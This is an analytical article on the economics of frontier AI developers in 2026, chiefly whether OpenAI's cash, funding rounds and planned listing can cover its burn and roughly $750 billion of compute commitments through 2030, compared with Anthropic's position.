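Developers of open-weight models publish the parameters, which lets other companies run the models on their own servers and sell access. Fireworks, for example, hosts Kimi K3, made by the Chinese developer Moonshot. These hosts don't pay to train the models and have little reason to serve a large free audience, so they can make a profit at a gross margin that would leave a frontier developer with heavy losses.

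Hosts rarely publish their margins. The best available figure is the estimate for Crusoe's DeepSeek-R1 service, which ranges from about a third to 66% depending on how busy the servers are. DeepSeek's own figure of 85% was theoretical, though it matches SemiAnalysis's estimate for Anthropic.

A host can't easily charge a premium because any competitor can offer the same model. At Crusoe's prices, the office task above would cost about 15 cents on DeepSeek-R1, less than a third of its cost on Opus 5.5. R1 dates from early 2025 and is much less capable than Opus 5.5, so it is not a substitute for difficult work. For easier work, newer open-weight models may be good enough. The coding tool Cursor built its Composer 2.5 model on an earlier version of Kimi, which gives it more control over its costs than buying everything from Anthropic would.

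Patience (2026), in *Patience on AI*, argues that open-weight models don't need to win market share to set prices, because a customer can use the cheaper option as a bargaining tool without switching to it. That should hold down margins most on routine tasks, where customers can easily replace one model with another. The pressure on Anthropic's margins is weaker for the hardest work, as long as its models stay clearly ahead of open-weight ones.

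## Can OpenAI fund the gap until 2030?

OpenAI probably has enough money in the bank or promised by investors to last until late 2028, but not until 2030. By its own forecasts, it will need roughly $40 billion to $100 billion more. The most obvious way to raise that much is a stock market listing, which it has postponed to 2027. The estimate depends heavily on revenue, because OpenAI has agreed to buy large amounts of computing that it may have to pay for even if customers don't use it.

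### Cash, funding rounds and the listing

The table compares OpenAI's sources of money in early 2026 with those in the latest reports. The cash figures come from 龙 and 杨, and those for the spring round come from OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) and Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026). Faisal's *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (2026) relays a Financial Times report on the autumn round and the listing.

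| Source of money | Earlier in 2026 | Latest report |
|---|---|---|
| Cash and securities | $40 billion at the start of the year, over $73 billion at the end of March | Over $100 billion at the end of September |
| Spring funding round | $110 billion announced in February | $122 billion promised by the close in March |
| Autumn funding round | $30 billion sought in September | About $11 billion secured, out of a reduced target of $20 billion |
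| Stock market listing | Expected in 2026 | First half of 2027 |

Investors did not pay the $122 billion all at once. OpenAI's cash rose by $33 billion in the first quarter even though the company burned $3.7 billion, so about $37 billion came in. If it burned $28 billion over the next two quarters, another $55 billion must have arrived by the end of September. That would leave about $30 billion of the spring round still to come, assuming OpenAI didn't borrow any of the money it received.

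The autumn round has gone less well. OpenAI first wanted a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion and has settled for $1.25 trillion. In October, sources described the round as an "opportunistic" bridge to the listing, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead*. That is harder to believe now that OpenAI has extended the deadline for investors. One financial adviser told the Financial Times that not a single wealthy client had shown interest. (24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) relays a higher figure from CNBC, which may include money that investors have promised but not yet paid.)

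OpenAI would find it hard to get affordable loans because it has no official credit rating, according to Kitson (2026) in *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation*. Radar Digital says the company may still turn to the debt market.

A listing could raise much more. Anthropic raised over $100 billion when it listed in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, below the $2 trillion first expected. Two investors told the Financial Times that OpenAI may have to list below $1.25 trillion. A lower valuation alone would not prevent OpenAI from raising $100 billion, which would require selling 8% of the company at $1.25 trillion or 10% at $1 trillion. The greater risk is that investors lose interest in AI companies altogether and OpenAI has to postpone its listing again.

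The next table estimates how long the money would last without a listing. It uses the December burn forecasts for 2026 and 2027 and the February forecasts for later years.

| | Change | Cash left |
|---|---|---|
| End of September 2026 | | $100 billion |
| Burn in the fourth quarter | −$14 billion | $86 billion |
| Autumn round, if it reaches its target | +$20 billion | $106 billion |
| Rest of the spring round (estimate) | +$30 billion | $136 billion |
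| Burn in 2027 | −$40 billion | $96 billion |
| Burn in 2028 | −$85 billion | $11 billion |
| Burn in 2029 | −$51 billion | −$40 billion |

The shortfall is larger under the July forecast, in which OpenAI burns $278 billion from 2026 to 2030. Subtracting the $85 billion it now expects to burn in the first two years leaves $193 billion for 2028 to 2030, about $97 billion more than the cash it would have. A listing the size of Anthropic's could cover either shortfall, though OpenAI would also want to keep some cash in reserve.

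### Suppliers who invest in their customer

Amazon put $50 billion into the spring round and Nvidia $30 billion, so two of OpenAI's suppliers provided about two-thirds of the money. OpenAI announced their investments on the same day as a partnership with Amazon and plans to use five gigawatts of capacity on Nvidia systems. That month it agreed to buy another $100 billion of computing from Amazon over eight years, twice what Amazon was investing.

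This raises the objection that the suppliers are financing their own sales. Suppose a chip maker buys $30 of shares in a customer, and the customer spends the $30 on chips that cost $10 to make. The chip maker reports $30 of revenue and $20 of profit, but it has $10 less cash and owns some shares. If the shares become worthless, it will have given the chips away. Anyone who counted the $30 as independent demand would overestimate the market for chips.

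The usual reply is that the chip maker is accepting shares as part of the payment, much as a carmaker lends money to people who buy its cars. The chip maker takes a risk and can make a large profit if OpenAI succeeds. The investment also doesn't count as revenue for OpenAI, which earned $22.4 billion from selling its products in the first nine months of 2026. Some investors also pay OpenAI. Landes, in *OpenAI’s $34 Billion Burn*, reports $303 million from Microsoft and $867 million from SoftBank in 2025. Even if all of that was revenue, it was only 9% of OpenAI's revenue that year.

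The reply is convincing about OpenAI's sales but less so about its funding. Amazon and Nvidia can invest on this scale because demand for AI computing is strong. If demand weakened, OpenAI would need more outside money when its suppliers had less to invest. The autumn round is a better test of what other investors will pay, because most of its expected participants are investment firms, such as Coatue and Sequoia Capital. These firms have so far been much less eager to invest than Amazon and Nvidia.

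### How purchase commitments bind

A developer that rents chips by the hour can return them when demand falls, so its computing bill is a variable cost. A developer that reserves capacity for several years gets a lower price but pays whether or not it uses the capacity, so its bill is a fixed cost. This arrangement is often called a take-or-pay agreement.

Reserving too little capacity is also expensive, as Anthropic found when it had to buy $5.0 billion of short-term computing in the third quarter. Reserving too much leaves a developer with idle chips and can leave it paying more than the current market price. Chip rental prices were high in August 2026, but in December The Information reported unsold servers and falling rental rates.

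Most of OpenAI's commitments don't appear on its balance sheet. This is normal, because a company usually records a debt to a supplier only after it has received the service. OpenAI's contracts aren't public, but agreements of this kind typically fall into a few types.

| Type of commitment | When payment is due | Options if revenue falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved capacity that is already running | On a fixed schedule, regardless of use | Use it for research, or rent it out if the contract allows |
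| Reserved capacity that is not yet built | Usually after delivery | Ask for a later start or a smaller order, perhaps for a fee |
| Letter of intent or option to buy | Only after a firm order | Don't place the order |
| OpenAI's own projects, such as a device or chip | As the work is done | Delay or cancel them |

A cloud provider that has borrowed money to build a data center for OpenAI needs OpenAI's payments to repay its lenders, so it can't easily release OpenAI from the contract. But it would also lose a lot if OpenAI went bankrupt, so it may accept slower payments. Large partners do sometimes renegotiate, as Microsoft did when it agreed to cap its share of OpenAI's revenue.

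Some of OpenAI's announced commitments were probably never firm. Its $1.4 trillion infrastructure plan had already shrunk by February, and Kitson says critics question how reliable its non-binding spending commitments are. Rolfes puts its infrastructure obligations at about $1.2 trillion but acknowledges that the announced figures overlap. For example, adding a chip order to the contract for the data center that will house the chips can count them twice. OpenAI's own estimate of about $750 billion through 2030 is probably a better guide to what it expects to pay.

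### If revenue comes in 20% below plan

Suppose a developer expects $100 of revenue and a gross margin of 52%, the low end of OpenAI's forecast range. It reserves $45 of capacity for serving customers and $40 for training. It also expects to spend $3 on payment fees and support, which vary with sales.

| | Plan | 20% less revenue, flexible capacity | 20% less revenue, committed capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
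| Revenue | $100 | $80 | $80 |
| Computing for customers | −$45 | −$36 | −$45 |
| Fees and support | −$3 | −$2.40 | −$2.40 |
| Gross profit | $52 | $41.60 | $32.60 |
| Gross margin | 52% | 52% | 41% |
| Computing for training | −$40 | −$40 | −$40 |
| Left for everything else | $12 | $1.60 | −$7.40 |

If the developer can return the capacity it doesn't need, its gross margin stays the same and its gross profit falls by 20%. If it can't, its gross margin falls by 11 percentage points and its gross profit by 37%, and it can no longer pay for its training, let alone its staff.

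A high margin gives some protection. When all direct costs are fixed and revenue falls 20% short, the earlier margin formula becomes:

new margin = 1 − (1 − planned margin) ÷ 0.8

| Planned gross margin | Margin after the shortfall | Fall in gross profit |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 16% | 61% |
| 52% | 40% | 38% |
| 67% | 59% | 30% |
| 85% | 81% | 24% |

The developer could also protect its gross margin by moving its idle chips to research, but it would still have $20 less revenue and nearly the same bills. After a disappointing year, OpenAI's cash burn would therefore be more informative than its gross margin.

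If OpenAI's 2027 revenue were 20% below the $105 billion it expects and it could not cut any payments, its cash burn that year would rise from $40 billion to $61 billion. It would then run out of money during 2028 unless it had raised more or cut its plans for that year.

### Anthropic's commitments

Anthropic has made a similar bet. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that Anthropic has committed to at least $475 billion of future cloud purchases, including at least $389.9 billion from Amazon, Alphabet, SpaceXAI and Microsoft. Chip leases bring the total to as much as $750 billion, about the same as OpenAI's. Anthropic owes much of this money however much customers use its models.

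Anthropic's customers have made much weaker commitments, and many can reduce their use or cancel with little or no notice. As of June 2026, Anthropic had only about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to earn, or roughly $1 for every $44 of cloud purchases it had promised. It has been trying to narrow the gap by offering discounts to companies that sign multi-year deals with a minimum spend. These deals make revenue more predictable, but the discounts lower the price of each token.

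| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Computing commitments | $475 billion, or up to $750 billion with chip leases | About $750 billion through 2030 |
| Third-quarter revenue, times four | $68 billion | $40 billion |
| Commitments divided by that revenue | 7 to 11 | 19 |
| Cash flow | +$2.6 billion in the third quarter, according to 杨 | About −$14 billion a quarter since April |

The contracts may cover different periods, so the ratios are only a rough guide. Still, Anthropic can afford a revenue shortfall more easily than OpenAI. In the first half of 2026, it spent $2.4 billion on serving tokens to customers, or 15% of its $16.28 billion revenue, according to Kahn. This supports SemiAnalysis's estimate of an 85% gross margin on inference. If revenue fell 20% short, that margin would drop only to about 81%. The effect would be larger on Anthropic's total computing bill, which includes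 training. In the first nine months of 2026, the same shortfall would have raised that bill from 57% of revenue to 71%.

### Outside estimates of the gap

Deutsche Bank projected that OpenAI's negative free cash flow would total $143 billion through 2029, according to Landes, who gives neither the date of the estimate nor its revenue assumptions. The figure lies between two of OpenAI's own forecasts for 2025 to 2029, $116 billion in autumn 2025 and $226 billion in February 2026, so the bank may have made its estimate before the February revision. The estimate now looks too low. OpenAI expects to burn $93 billion from 2025 to 2027, which would leave $50 billion of the bank's total for 2028 and 2029 combined. In February, OpenAI forecast $136 billion for those two years.

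In June 2026 Rolfes estimated that OpenAI would stop burning cash at a gross margin of about 54% on $30 billion of revenue, falling to 42% on $100 billion. These margins would produce gross profits of $16 billion and $42 billion, too little to cover OpenAI's other costs. Research, marketing and administration cost around $15 billion in the third quarter, an annual rate of about $60 billion. Even if those costs stopped growing, OpenAI would need a gross margin of about 57% on $105 billion of revenue to cover them.

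Rolfes also calculated that OpenAI would need free cash flow of about $95 billion to $105 billion in 2030 to justify a valuation of $852 billion, assuming a 10% annual return for investors and 3% annual growth after 2030. Scaled up to the current valuation of $1.25 trillion, that is about $140 billion to $154 billion. OpenAI's February forecast for 2030 was $39 billion. The method probably overstates the cash needed, because a company that had just reached $280 billion of revenue would likely grow faster than 3% a year for some time. But it helps explain why investors are reluctant to pay the current price.

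Other parts of the note now look wrong. Rolfes warned that computing commitments would reach $80 billion in 2028, more than projected revenue of roughly $62 billion. But $62 billion was OpenAI's forecast for 2027, which the company has since raised to $105 billion. Rolfes also saw no data to support the acceleration OpenAI needed to reach $30 billion of revenue in 2026, but that acceleration came in the third quarter.

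### Will growth cover the commitments?

OpenAI took in $22.4 billion of revenue in the first nine months of the year, three-quarters of the $30 billion it had forecast for the full year. With a run rate of roughly $50 billion at the end of September, it should easily beat that forecast. 杨 reports that the company expects nearly $13 billion in the fourth quarter, which would bring the year's revenue to about $35 billion.

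The run rate still disappointed some. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that it was $20 billion below what OpenAI had told investors a month earlier. The fourth-quarter forecast of $13 billion, or $52 billion a year, fits the lower figure. But it implies that sales will barely rise above September's level for the rest of 2026. Either OpenAI is being cautious or its run rate includes sales that won't recur every month.

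The best evidence that growth will cover OpenAI's commitments is how quickly expected revenue has risen. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports that third-quarter revenue was almost three times its level a year earlier. If revenue reaches $105 billion in 2027 and then grows evenly to the $350 billion that OpenAI forecast in July for 2030, it will total about $880 billion from 2026 to 2030, more than the $750 billion of computing commitments. Anthropic's computing costs have fallen sharply relative to its revenue, which also shows how fast the balance between the two can change.

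The best evidence on the other side is that OpenAI's costs have kept rising with its revenue. It now expects 17% more revenue in 2026 than it did in February, but also expects to burn 80% more cash. Total revenue of $880 billion would leave only $130 billion after the computing commitments, and research staff, marketing and other costs would far exceed that. The bills also come due before much of the revenue arrives, because about two-fifths of the $880 billion is expected in 2030. If revenue were 20% lower each year, the total would be $705 billion, which would not cover even the computing commitments.

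According to Rolfes, 41% of OpenAI's subscribers cancel within a year, while 88% of its business customers stay. OpenAI has to replace the subscribers it loses before it can grow, and it cannot cancel its computing contracts in the meantime.

The most important number in the dispute is the 2027 revenue forecast of $105 billion, which is demanding but possible. To meet it, revenue would have to grow about 30% every quarter from $13 billion in the fourth quarter of 2026. Revenue grew 18% in the second quarter of 2026 and 49% in the third, and OpenAI expects about 30% in the fourth. At 18% a quarter, 2027 revenue would be about $80 billion, 24% below the forecast.

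Revenue in the first quarter of 2027 may give investors an early indication before the listing. It would be about $17 billion with growth of 30% and about $15 billion with growth of 18%.
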